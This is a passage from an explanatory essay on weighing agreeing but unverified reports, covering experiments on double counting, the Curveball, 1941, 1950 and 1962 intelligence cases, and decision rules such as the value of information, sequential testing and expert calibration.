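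Some of the double counting and some of the undervaluing could arise because people become moderately more confident with each extra report, whether or not it comes from a separate source. They would then overvalue four articles about one expert and undervalue four separate witnesses. This would fit most of the results with equally reliable sources, although none of these experiments tested both errors on the same people. It would not explain why weaker support made Chris less convincing.

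### Time pressure and real decisions

None of these experiments tested the effect of a tight deadline. Yousif and colleagues let people read for as long as they liked, as did Connor Desai and colleagues. Enke and Zimmermann set a limit of five minutes per guess, but people who corrected for the overlap took only 2.2 minutes on average.

Their figures do show that taking longer doesn't reliably prevent double-counting. People who took more time double-counted slightly less, but at that rate someone who ignored the overlap would need about four extra minutes to remove it. Tripling the payments made people think for longer but did not improve their guesses. Given a longer deadline, someone who hasn't noticed that reports overlap may just spend more time on the wrong calculation. Haste could still do harm, since a person who would spot the overlap in two minutes might miss it in twenty seconds.

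The laboratory tasks are easier than the official's in several ways. Enke and Zimmermann explained exactly how each message was produced and admitted only people who correctly answered questions about it. Phillips and colleagues supplied every error rate. The official has to guess both the error rates and the connections between the sources. Each source also has reasons to slant its report, a feature none of these experiments included. But most participants stood to gain or lose little or nothing from their answers, and the official can telephone the contractor and ask where the figures came from.

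Practice did little to reduce double counting in the laboratory. Enke and Zimmermann also ran a market in which people traded assets using overlapping messages. After every round, the traders learned each asset's true value and their own profits and losses, and they could watch everyone else's bids. Prices were still too high when double counting made people too optimistic and too low when it made them too pessimistic.

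Some evidence comes from more realistic material. Enke and Zimmermann showed people newspaper reports of forecasts for the German economy, where one research institute had contributed to a joint forecast and also published its own. Participants again seemed to count the institute's view twice. Repeated sources are also common outside the laboratory. Connor Desai and colleagues describe a 2018 study of 45 blogs that denied climate science. About 80% of them relied on the same blog about polar bears, whose author had done no original research on the animals.

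## What does history show about acting on agreeing but unverified reports?

Intelligence services face deadlines and sources with a stake in the outcome, which those experiments left out. Inquiries and historians have since compared some of the reports these services received with what was true. In 2003 US leaders believed agreeing reports that were false, whereas Stalin in 1941 and US officials in 1950 rejected agreeing reports that were true. In 1962 the US government used such reports to decide where to send a spy plane.

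### Iraq's mobile weapons plants, 2000 to 2003

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Previously they had said only that it could have them. They changed their view largely because of information that Iraq was making biological agents in factories mounted on trucks and railway wagons, where inspectors would not find them.

Iraq had no such factories. President Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to study the failure. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) said the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. The report's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, traced the claim about mobile plants almost entirely to one man, code-named Curveball.

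*The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) recounts that Curveball, an Iraqi who presented himself as a chemical engineer, arrived in Germany in November 1999 and asked for asylum. The German foreign intelligence service questioned him and shared the results with the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the US Defense Department that gathers information from human sources. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, but between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent other US agencies almost 100 reports from him.

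On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations Security Council. According to the transcript published by the White House (2003), he described an eyewitness account, said other sources had corroborated it, and cited four people. The WMD Commission later matched these people to sources in the agencies' files.

| As Powell described them | Reports on mobile plants | What investigators found |
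|---|---|---|
| A chemical engineer (Curveball) | About 100 | He made it up |
| A civil engineer | 1 | He took it back in October 2003 |
| A source "in a position to know" | 1 | The information did not come directly from him |
| An Iraqi major who had defected | 1 | Two services had judged him a fabricator by May 2002 |

#### How many sources were there?

Someone who heard Powell's speech would have counted four sources. If they were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 4, as in the water example, they would raise a 10% probability to 97%. Without the major, the probability would be 88%, and with Curveball alone it would be 31%.

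Unlike Powell's audience, US officials could have known about the major. Defense HUMINT had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but had not withdrawn his report or attached the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise that the report was his. By July they were using the report again, and in the October estimate they cited a *Vanity Fair* article that quoted him as an unnamed defector. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check Powell's speech, but did not realise that the passage came from the major.

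The number of reports also made the evidence look broader than it was. The agencies attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources", although nearly all the reporting came from Curveball. The WMD Commission noticed a similar problem in the president's daily briefings, where repeated items on one topic seemed to confirm each other even when they came from the same source. People made the same mistake in the experiments with news articles that all cited one expert.

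Several officials assumed that somebody else had better evidence. The head of the CIA's European division, whom Prados identifies as Tyler Drumheller, told the WMD Commission that he heard serious doubts about Curveball in the autumn of 2002 but thought them "no big deal". He could not imagine that the case rested on this one man. The CIA's head of operations also did not know how much the case depended on Curveball.

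Powell's staff seem to have got the same impression. Zick, in *A Bit of a Credibility Gap*, quotes a press report in which Powell's chief of staff said that at a briefing the day before the speech, two CIA officials described several sources whose stories had been independently corroborated.

The four sources also agreed on less than it seemed. Curveball gave vivid details, saying for example that production always began at midnight on Thursdays because the Iraqis did not expect inspectors on the Muslim holy day. By Powell's account, the other three confirmed only that Iraq had mobile plants or laboratories. That agreement was much less striking than independent agreement on the midnight start would have been, because UN inspectors had picked up hints of mobile plants in the 1990s and the idea was already in circulation.

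#### Did the sources share an origin or an interest?

Some writers allege that the whole story had one origin. *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006), a commentary on Military.com, traces it to a former US marine who worked with UN inspectors. In this account, he passed the idea to Ahmed Chalabi, who led the exile group Iraqi National Congress, and Chalabi passed it to both German and American officials. The Irish Times' *Cynical attitude in CIA to war details revealed* repeats a belief that Curveball was a close relative of Chalabi.

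The WMD Commission did not support this. It reported that the CIA's postwar investigations found no link between Curveball and the Iraqi National Congress. The group's representatives had introduced the major to US officials, but the Commission said sources connected to the group had very little influence on the agencies' overall conclusions. However, it added that the agencies generally cannot tell whether sources run by foreign services have ties to the group.

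The sources could have made the same false claim without conspiring, because at least three of them had something to gain from it, much like the official's three sources on the water supply. Curveball and the civil engineer were both seeking asylum. The CIA came to believe that Curveball invented his story to speed up his application after officials told him to wait his turn. One CIA officer noticed that he became less helpful once he no longer needed help with resettlement. The major came from a group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

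Their reports also went through the same weak vetting. Defense HUMINT handled all three men, but it saw itself as a "conduit" for Curveball's information and left analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts could judge whether his story was technically plausible, but not whether he had been where he claimed.

#### What could officials have checked?

In December 2002 a CIA official listed reasons to believe Curveball. His account was detailed and technical, and some of the buildings he described existed. UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation", and American contractors had confirmed that his design could work. Another émigré had reported that Iraq was filling munitions at a mobile plant.

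Except for the émigré's report, this was weak evidence, because a liar who knew some engineering and had visited the sites could have passed the same tests. Another CIA officer objected at the time that the supporting information showed only that Curveball had been to a location, and that he might have learned some of the rest from published material.

Satellite images already offered a better test of Curveball's account. He had described trucks driving in and out of a site called Djerf al-Naddaf, but in 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that the images showed a wall across the route. Most analysts concluded that the wall was temporary, partly because the Iraqis had once broken and rebuilt a section of it, and some speculated that Iraq had built it to mislead people studying satellite images. UN inspectors visited on 9 February 2003, four days after Powell's speech and more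 than five weeks before the invasion. They found that the wall was permanent and saw nothing to support Curveball's account.

The analysts used Iraqi deception to explain other failures too. In a 2001 memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM", the UN inspection body, "indicate they are well hidden". Any plants that existed were well hidden, but the failed searches were also evidence that there were none. Suppose inspectors would miss real plants 90% of the time and would always find nothing if there were none. A failed search then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which slightly lowers the probability that the plants exist. A failed search could never raise that probability, however good Iraq was at hiding things.

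The CIA could also have insisted on meeting Curveball. An American official on loan to the CIA had met him once, in May 2000, to see whether he had been exposed to biological agents or vaccinated against them. The result was inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had told the Americans that he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

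Time pressure explains only part of this. Powell's team had about a week to review the speech, but the agencies had held Curveball's reports for three years. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify his information and urged very careful thought before using it. By then there was little time for new enquiries, but checking whether anyone had issued a fabrication notice about the major would still have been quick.

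#### Who knew about the doubts?

Former officials disagree about who heard these warnings. Drumheller says a German representative told him over lunch in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. He says he later warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, in person, and raised the problem with the director, George Tenet, by phone the night before the speech. Tenet agrees that they spoke that night but denies discussing Curveball. According to Prados, Tenet also wrote that the German later denied using the word "fabricator" and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify. McLaughlin said he did not know the material came from a likely fabricator and would never have let Powell use it if he had.

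The WMD Commission concluded that McLaughlin had heard the doubts in some form, but perhaps not in full. It found no evidence that CIA leaders passed them on to Powell. The criticism had become milder as it moved up the agency and as people put it in writing.

German officials gave different accounts too. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Germans say U.S. used bad Iraq data*, a German intelligence supervisor claims that his service had always told the Americans the story was unproven, and that Powell misstated it. Another German official told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the service had believed in the mobile plants. Both accounts could be true, since the service could have believed the story while telling the Americans it was unproven.

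The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* makes harsher allegations, that the CIA ignored repeated warnings and punished employees who proved that Curveball had lied. The WMD Commission blamed poor intelligence work and management, and found no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysts' judgments before the war. It did report that, after the war, managers were slow to give up Curveball's claims because they worried about how a retreat would look.

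#### Why one source was enough

The WMD Commission thought even a better-run agency might have made this mistake, because it came mainly from what analysts already believed. Iraq had used chemical weapons and had concealed a large biological programme until 1995. Analysts had underestimated its weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to do so again. The Commission considered their suspicion reasonable, but thought they had come to presume that Iraq had the weapons and to require proof that it did not.

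Under Bayes' rule, a report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a probability of 80% to 94%, so an analyst who began at 80% could reach high confidence with Curveball as the only source. Most of that confidence would come from the analyst's prior, but a policymaker who read about "multiple sensitive sources" would not know that.

The analysts also trusted Curveball partly because his story fitted their expectations, and then treated the story as new evidence for those expectations. It is reasonable to trust a source somewhat more when the story is plausible, but using that extra trust to become more confident in the same story counts the expectation twice.

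The final confirmation was circular because it relied on Curveball himself. In spring 2003 American and allied forces found two trailers in Iraq, and in May the CIA presented them as probable weapons plants. When officials showed Curveball photographs of them, he recognised parts like those he had described. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Investigators also established that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began there, and that he was abroad in 1998 when he said he saw a fatal accident at a plant. The CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May.

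### Stalin and the German invasion, 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Steury (2006), reviewing David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings that Stalin received in 1940 and 1941. They came from Soviet agents in Europe and Japan, British and American leaders, and even the German ambassador in Moscow.

Stalin had good reason to distrust some of these people. Britain was at war with Germany and would gain a great deal if the Soviet Union joined in, so Winston Churchill would have wanted to warn Stalin of a German attack whether or not one was coming. That made his warning weak evidence. Stalin's own agents did not share Britain's interest. Suppose ten independent British warnings each had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and three independent reports from Soviet agents each had a ratio of 3. Together, the British warnings would multiply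 the odds of an attack by 2.6, and the agents' reports would multiply them by 27.

Many of the people who gave the 87 warnings had probably noticed the same German troop movements, so the warnings did not amount to 87 independent confirmations. Steury also thinks Murphy was too ready to treat every report as a warning. For instance, German troop movements in July 1940 may have had nothing to do with an attack.

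The warnings also gave different dates for the attack, and Soviet military intelligence described some of the warnings as British provocations, according to a historian quoted in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*. Each date that passed without an attack would have made the next warning look less credible.

The Germans supplied innocent explanations for a troop buildup that everyone could see. In two letters that Murphy found in published Russian sources, Hitler assured Stalin that the troops were in the east to escape British bombing and to hide preparations for an invasion of Britain. Steury notes that some people may doubt the letters are genuine. According to an unsigned account on Weapons and Warfare, German agents also spread the story that Hitler was massing troops to extort concessions. If Stalin believed this, he could learn little from seeing the troops, because he would expect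 them whether Hitler was bluffing or about to attack.

Steury writes that Stalin was convinced Hitler would not attack until he had dealt with Britain. Once Stalin suspected a conspiracy to deceive him, even slight ambiguities seemed to confirm it. Deception was a real possibility, since the Germans were deceiving him, just as it later was for the American analysts studying Iraq, which had misled inspectors before. But both Stalin and the analysts used it to explain away evidence that did not fit their beliefs.

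Stalin's reactions also affected what his intelligence officers told him. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence until 1940, insisted on telling him the truth and was later shot. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that Stalin would not like, and prospered. Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence, kept passing on his agents' warnings. In a memoir excerpted in Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), Fitin describes a conversation with Stalin on 17 June that left him in constant alarm. On the morning of the invasion he was still wondering whether the warnings were disinformation.

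Stalin's intelligence services thoroughly checked the German build-up, but nobody could verify Hitler's intentions. Stalin avoided anything that might provoke Germany, and even let German aircraft fly reconnaissance missions over Soviet territory. On 21 June a German soldier crossed the lines and said Germany would attack the next morning. Greenspan recounts that Stalin then ordered border troops to full readiness, but told them not to yield to provocation. The Germans encircled hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers and destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground.

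### South Korea's warnings, 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. South Korean officials had warned the United States of an attack, but they also wanted more American weapons, and US officials discounted their warnings as self-serving.

It is hard to say how large such a discount should be. *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) argues that the usual methods for evaluating information hide such subjective judgments instead of guiding them. Suppose the chance of an invasion in a given month was 2%, and the South Koreans would raise the alarm 90% of the time if one was coming and 30% of the time if not. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so an alarm raises the probability to about 6%. An official would still be right to think an invasion unlikely, but would be wrong to ignore the warning, because the risk had roughly tripled.

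False alarms before the Korean War made the real attack harder to recognise. According to an account in the files of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, South Korea's army went on alert twice in May 1950 and once in June for attacks that did not come. Two days before North Korea invaded, American advisers asked about the latest estimates and were told that there would be no invasion for a considerable time.

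The build-up was real, and the Americans did not have to rely on South Korea's reports of it. Roy Appleman's army history of the war, reproduced on Korean War Online, describes how North Korea increased its training and prepared hidden supply dumps. In April 1950 China sent it 12,000 veterans of the Chinese army, in addition to about 16,000 already in North Korea. The account in the NSA files agrees that American officers in Korea had accurate information about the build-up throughout.

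US analysts saw the build-up but misread its purpose. LAist reports that in January 1950 the CIA said North Korea's gradual movement of troops southwards was probably a defence against an "offensively minded" South Korean army. Citizendium's *Intelligence on the Korean War* says the CIA thought that the North could not win without Soviet help, and that such help would be part of a worldwide Communist offensive. The CIA saw no sign of such an offensive in Europe, so it did not expect an invasion of South Korea.

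This reasoning failed because the Soviet Union could support a war in Korea without starting one elsewhere. The CIA's *Two Strategic Intel Mistakes* describes how North Korean leader Kim Il-sung went to Moscow in early 1950 to discuss his invasion plan with Stalin, who told him to consult Mao Zedong. Stalin and Mao both eventually supported the plan.

As in 1941, nobody could check intentions, but US officials could have checked their assumption that a local attack was impossible. They had evidence from sources with different interests. American officers could see the military preparations, and intercepted messages showed large Soviet shipments of bandages and medicines to North Korea and Manchuria from February 1950. According to Citizendium, the shipments made sense only after the invasion. But the intercepts did not depend on South Korea's honesty, so they could have supported its warnings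 if someone had compared the two.

The US Army's history of wartime policy, also on Korean War Online, describes reports from the Far East that pointed to a strong possibility of action towards the end of June. Poor evaluation and distribution kept these reports from the right people in Washington, and the attack surprised US political and military leaders.

### Missiles in Cuba, 1962

Cuban refugees began telling American interviewers about Soviet missiles well before any arrived. Many of them wanted the United States to overthrow Fidel Castro, and some had mistaken other equipment for missiles. American analysts checked their reports against aerial photographs, found that many were wrong, and became sceptical. When the Soviet Union began to install anti-aircraft missiles in the summer of 1962, few refugees could tell these defensive missiles from nuclear ones.

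US intelligence agencies also doubted that the Soviet Union would take such a risk. In an estimate of 19 September, when the first missiles were already in Cuba, they concluded that basing nuclear missiles there would not fit how the Soviet Union usually behaved.

Some of the reports that reached Washington that month were more useful than the earlier ones. Agents and refugees described convoys with trailers longer than anti-aircraft missiles would need, and analysts could compare the size of the loads with known Soviet missiles. Some reports pointed to the area around San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, where analysts could look for signs of construction.

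Officials hesitated to send a U-2 spy plane over the area, partly because they feared the new anti-aircraft missiles would shoot it down. A U-2 finally flew over San Cristóbal on 14 October, and analysts identified medium-range missiles in the photographs the next day. The human reports helped narrow the search, though they were only part of the reason for the choice of target. Because the photographs were independent evidence, the government did not have to decide whether the refugees were honest.

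Prados writes that Powell modelled his speech about Iraq on the one Adlai Stevenson gave to the Security Council during the Cuban missile crisis. Stevenson had photographs of the missile sites. For the mobile plants, Powell had drawings, which looked like evidence but only illustrated what his sources had described.

### Comparing the four cases

| | Origin of the reports | What sources stood to gain | What officials expected | What a check could settle |
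|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | Almost all from one man | Asylum, or an American invasion | Hidden weapons | Whether Curveball's account of a site was accurate |
| Soviet Union, 1941 | Many people, some watching the same troops | An ally for Britain, but nothing similar for Soviet agents | No attack while Germany was fighting Britain | The build-up, but not Hitler's intentions |
| Korea, 1950 | South Korean and American observers | American weapons for South Korea | No attack without a wider Soviet offensive | The build-up, but not Kim's intentions |
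| Cuba, 1962 | Many refugees and some agents | American action against Castro | No nuclear missiles | Whether the missiles were there |

Sources with a stake in the outcome were sometimes right. Exiles and asylum seekers misled the United States about Iraq, but Churchill was right about Germany, and so were the South Koreans and some of the Cuban refugees in their own cases. A source's stake makes its report weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the claim less likely than it was before the report. Stalin and the US officials in 1950 would have done better to discount the sources that had a stake and then look at what the others were reporting.

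Reports sharing a common origin were a serious problem mainly in the Iraqi case. In 1941 and 1950 there was at least some independent evidence, but leaders explained it away or did not receive it. More independent sources might not have helped Stalin much, since he already had many and distrusted them as a group.

People's expectations mattered in all four cases. The American analysts expected weapons in Iraq and accepted weak evidence for them, while Stalin and the US officials in 1950 expected no attack and rejected stronger evidence. In 1962 the agencies' expectation was also wrong, but the photographs were clear enough to change their minds within a day. A photograph is less helpful if people can reinterpret it, as the Iraq analysts did when they decided the wall at Djerf al-Naddaf was temporary.

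The 1962 check was also easier than the other governments' task in one respect, because a missile site is a physical object in a fixed place. Stalin could not have learned from a photograph whether Hitler meant to attack. A photograph of one empty site in Iraq could have shown that Curveball's account was wrong, but not that Iraq had no mobile plants.

### Why famous cases cannot give a success rate

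These cases are famous because of how they ended, so they cannot show how often agreeing reports are right. Suppose governments receive 1,000 sets of agreeing warnings about surprise attacks, of which 50 are true, and ignore them all. Historians will find agreeing warnings before each of the 50 attacks, but few people will write about the 950 false warnings. A reader of those histories might conclude that such warnings are always right, although 95% were false.

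Different cases would give the opposite impression. Someone who studied only wars that governments started on false information would find that agreeing reports were always wrong. Intelligence successes attract less attention than either kind of failure. The WMD Commission reported some solid successes in the same volume as its findings on Iraq, but the successes are much less well known.

Hindsight also affects which reports people notice within a case. Shipments of bandages looked like an obvious warning after the invasion of South Korea, but before it analysts would have seen them among many other shipments with harmless explanations. The WMD Commission called hindsight an "occupational hazard" of its work and did not blame the agencies for failing to learn what only a few of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew.

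Correct warnings would be hard to count even with complete records, because a true warning can look like a false alarm if the government acts on it and the enemy calls off the attack. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes three ways agencies judge their analysis and finds none of them perfect: whether it met professional standards, whether it was accurate and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. Judged only by the difference they made, Curveball's false reports would rank above the correct warnings from Stalin's agents, which had almost no effect.

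To estimate a success rate, researchers would need a list of agreeing reports compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, including reports that nobody acted on. They would also need to record which sources shared an origin, or Curveball's reports alone could count as almost 100 failures.

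## What can be checked before the deadline, and when should one act?

The official can close the water supply without being sure it is contaminated, as long as contamination is likely enough to justify the expense and disruption.

Suppose closing the supply costs *C*, and prevents a loss *L* if the water is contaminated. Leaving the water running then has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of contamination. Closing costs *C* either way. So the official should close the supply if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or:

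*p* > *C* / *L*

Closing is justified when the probability of contamination exceeds the ratio of the harm from closing to the harm from contamination. If closing would do half as much harm as contamination, the threshold is 50%. Three independent reports bring the probability to 88%, which is enough to justify closing, but three reports that may share an origin bring it only to 41%.

The stakes can matter more than the quality of the sources. If the harm from contamination were 10 instead of 2, the threshold for acting would be 10%, the same as the official's starting probability. A single report would then be enough, and it would hardly matter whether the other two were copies. Two officials who agree about the evidence may therefore disagree about what to do because they judge the harm differently.

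*L* includes only the loss that closing would prevent. If people have been drinking the water for a week and half the harm is already done, *L* falls from 2 to 1, and closing is not worthwhile even if the contamination is certain.

### What is a provenance check worth?

The laboratory is too slow, but the official can telephone the three sources and ask who took each sample and when, and whether they have spoken to each other. This provenance check does not verify the claim, but it can still improve the decision.

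This example again assumes a 50% chance that all three sources are repeating one engineer, and that the calls would settle whether they are. Given that the reports agree, the calls have an 82% chance of revealing a common origin. If they do, the probability of contamination is 31%, and the official leaves the water running, with an expected loss of 0.31 × 2, or 0.62. If the sources turn out to be independent, the probability of contamination is 88%, and the official closes the supply, with a loss of 1. The expected loss with the calls is therefore 0.82 × 0.62 + 0.18 × 1, or about 0.69.

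| What the official knows before deciding | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Only that the three reports agree | 0.82 |
| Also whether they have a common origin | 0.69 |
| Also whether the water is contaminated | 0.41 |

A few telephone calls save about 0.14, roughly a third of what full verification would save. Full verification would save 0.41, because the official would then order a closure only in the 41% of cases that need one.

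Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, define the expected value of information as the expected payoff from deciding after seeing a result, minus the expected payoff from deciding now. It depends on how likely the result is to change the decision and how much better the new decision would be.

Calling the sources is therefore useful only if the official's threshold for acting is between 31% and 88%. If the threshold were 10%, the official would close the supply whatever the sources said, and could skip the calls.

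The check also has to be fairly reliable. Suppose the sources sometimes hide a common origin, so that the calls reveal it only 80% of the time. The probability of contamination after the official finds no common origin is then 61% instead of 88%, and the value of the check falls by almost half, to 0.08. If the calls revealed a common origin only half the time, the probability after finding none would be 48%, which is still below the threshold, so the check would be worthless.

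People who are too sure of themselves tend to undervalue checks. An official who saw only a 1% chance of a common origin would value the calls at 0.02, and might not bother to make them. Hammitt and Shlyakhter review evidence that such overconfidence is common. When people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, the true value fell outside them 20% to 45% of the time. Overconfidence can also make information look more valuable than it is, and they construct an example where this happens. But they expect undervaluation in many problems of risk, including those where the harm is proportional to the uncertain quantity.

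### The cost of waiting

Suppose the loss from contaminated water builds up evenly over the five days until the laboratory reports, and a closure causes a loss of 1 whenever it starts. The result would be worth 0.41 if it were available today, but it will be worth nothing for this decision in five days because a closure could no longer prevent any of the loss.

The telephone calls are a much better use of time. At 41% the official would have left the water running anyway, so the delay does harm only if the calls show that the sources are independent and the official then closes the supply later than would have been best. On these assumptions, each hour of checking adds less than 0.003 to the expected loss, and a morning of calls adds about 0.01. The calls would be worth making even if they took the full 48 hours.

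Waiting does more harm when someone would otherwise act at once. If the loss from contamination were 3, the threshold would be 33%, and the official should close the supply on the present evidence. A provenance check could still change that decision, since 31% is below the threshold, but it would reduce the expected loss by only 0.06. If the water kept running during the check, the delay would cancel that benefit in about 16 hours.

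Reports that are too weak to justify the final action may still justify a check. In 1962, for example, reports from Cuba were a reason to send a spy plane.

### When to stop asking

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a general rule for when to stop gathering evidence. Someone testing a batch of shells, for example, can stop early if the first few results are clear and continue if they are mixed, instead of deciding in advance how many to fire.

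Wald's sequential test multiplies the likelihood ratios of the observations as they come in, and stops when the product crosses one of two boundaries. If α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and β the acceptable rate of missed problems, the boundaries are approximately:

upper boundary = (1 − β) / α

lower boundary = β / (1 − α)

Suppose the official can question many independent sources and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate. The boundaries are then 18 and about 0.11. Each report of contamination multiplies the product by 4, and each denial divides it by 4. So the official should close the supply once reports of contamination outnumber denials by three, and leave it running once denials outnumber reports of contamination by two.

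This takes an average of 4.5 sources if the water is contaminated and 3.2 if it is clean. The error rates, 1.5% for false alarms and 6% for misses, are lower than the official asked for because the product usually overshoots the boundary. An official who fixed the number of sources in advance would need eight to do as well. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, with independent observations, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

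These boundaries leave out the prior probability and the losses. With both included, the rule is to keep gathering evidence as long as it is expected to prevent more loss than gathering it causes. After two independent reports, the probability of contamination is 64%, so the official would close the supply. There is a 42% chance that a third source would deny contamination, which would lower the probability to 31% and lead the official to keep the supply open. Asking that source therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.16.

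After three agreeing reports, checking one more source is worth nothing, because even a denial would leave the probability at 64% and the decision unchanged. Checking two more is worth about 0.04, because both might deny the claim, which would change the decision. People who consider only one more source at a time can therefore stop checking too soon.

As the deadline approaches, the two boundaries move closer together because there is less time for new evidence to change the decision. At the deadline they meet at the action threshold, and the official must decide whether to act.

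The rule assumes that each new source adds independent information. If there is an even chance that the sources are all repeating one engineer, no number of agreeing reports will raise the probability above about 41%. An official who needs a probability of 50% to act could keep asking such sources until the deadline without reaching that threshold. The official would learn more by asking the first three where their information came from.

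### Partial and reversible action

Instead of closing the supply or leaving it alone, the official could issue a notice telling people to boil their water. Suppose the notice causes a loss of 0.2 but prevents half the loss expected from leaving the supply alone. Its total expected loss is then 0.2 + *p*, which makes it the best choice when the probability *p* is between 20% and 80%.

At 41%, the notice has an expected loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for making the provenance check and then choosing between the two original options. Once the notice is available, the check reduces the expected loss by only 0.01, because the notice is nearly as good as the best alternative whether or not the sources are independent. So if a partial measure with a low expected loss is available, it may be better to take it at once than to spend time checking the sources. But the measure has to work against the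 suspected danger. Boiling water, for example, kills bacteria but does not remove most chemicals.

If the official can reverse an action with little loss, they can act today without waiting for tomorrow's information. Suppose closing the supply causes a loss of 0.2 a day and the official can reopen it at any time. Suppose also that contamination would cause a loss of 3 over the five days, or 0.6 a day. Leaving the water running for a day then has an expected loss of 0.41 × 0.6, or about 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 from closing. The official should close the supply today, make the calls, and reopen it tomorrow if the sources turn out to share an origin. This plan has an expected loss of 0.95, compared with 1 for staying closed all five days.

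Reopening is rarely this simple. The town might have to flush the pipes, and a mayor who has issued a warning may not want to withdraw it a day later. It helps to decide beforehand, and to say publicly, what finding would end the measure.

### Repeated false alarms

A low threshold produces many false alarms. An official who closes the supply whenever the probability reaches 10% will be wrong in up to nine closures out of ten. That may still be the right policy if contamination does ten times as much harm as a closure, but residents may start to ignore the warnings.

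The official can include this effect in the expected loss from acting. Suppose each false alarm does an extra 0.5 of damage by making people less likely to follow the next warning. The expected loss from closing is then 1 + 0.5 × (1 − *p*), and the action threshold rises from 50% to 60%.

Missing a real contamination also destroys trust, which is a reason to lower the threshold for acting again. False alarms affect officials as well as the public, as they did in Korea before the invasion of 1950. A false alarm should change how officials treat the next warning only if it is evidence about the source or the chance of a future attack. If the official closed the supply at a 60% probability of contamination, four in ten such closures should be false alarms, so one of them is no reason to trust the next warning less.

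### When the source sets the deadline

The deadline may itself be another unverified report. If the contractor is the one who says that the official must decide tonight, the claim comes from someone who might not want a check.

Urgency is weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest people also press for quick action in an emergency. It is better to test whether the deadline is real. If the water could make people seriously ill within hours, hospitals may already be seeing cases, and the official can call them. The official can also ask what would be lost by waiting one more day, and offer a short, reversible measure in the meantime, such as a notice to boil water. A contractor worried about the town's health should welcome the notice, but one who wants the contract for a full closure may object to it.

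Decision-makers also set deadlines for themselves. Inspectors reached Djerf al-Naddaf within a week of Powell's speech to the Security Council and found the permanent wall. The danger he described would not have grown much in that time.

### Taking answers separately

Several quick checks can show how far to trust a group of sources. The easiest is to get each source's answer before it hears the others' answers.

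Hastie (2011), in *Group Processes in Intelligence Analysis*, advises teams of analysts to encourage independence while they gather information and to seek agreement only later. His reason is that a team can collect more information than one person, and its members' errors can cancel out, but only if they start from different positions. He also concludes from research on teams that most are too large and not diverse enough, and suggests about five members.

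Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that some researchers have found crowds do worse when their members can communicate, presumably because their errors become correlated. But discussion can spread evidence that only a few people have. Taking written answers first, then allowing discussion, keeps a record of what each person thought before hearing the others.

Hastie also describes a theoretical result by Calvert that, under many conditions, a colleague inclined to agree with you is a more reliable source of contrary information than one inclined to disagree. As with a statement against interest, someone who usually agrees with you probably has a reason for objecting.

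Questioning sources separately cannot undo earlier contact. If the supplier, the campaign group and the contractor all spoke to the engineer last week, they will still agree when the official questions them separately. Separate questioning does make it easier to compare details, such as whether all three give the same odd figure.

### Test questions with known answers

Another approach is to ask sources questions whose answers are already known. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for testing experts this way. Each expert gives a central estimate and a range for every question, including the test questions. The method scores experts on calibration, which is how closely the true values fall inside their ranges as often as those ranges imply, and on information, which is how narrow the ranges are. It then gives experts with better scores more weight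 on the questions that matter.

Test questions can also reveal shared errors, because their answers are known and one can measure how the sources' errors correlate. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) studied 28 panels of experts who had answered such questions on topics including water pollution and office rents. They recorded whether each expert's central estimate was above or below the true value, and tested whether the experts on a panel erred independently.

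They rejected independence in 12 of the 26 panels for which they report a result. They thought many people would have expected more dependence. However, the panels where they found no dependence had mostly answered fewer test questions, so some of those experts may have shared errors that the test could not detect.

In one panel, eight experts answered 23 test questions about how material spreads through the air. All eight answered too low on eight of the questions, which would be expected less than once if their errors were unrelated. The average correlation between the experts, measured by whether their answers were too high or too low, was 0.55. With that correlation, the formula for the effective number of sources gives roughly 1.6 for the whole panel.

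Kallen and Cooke then compared ways of combining the experts' answers in two of the panels, using a score that multiplies calibration by information.

| Method | Spread through the air | Office rents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Weights based on test questions | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| A formula that models dependence | 0.003 | 0.03 |

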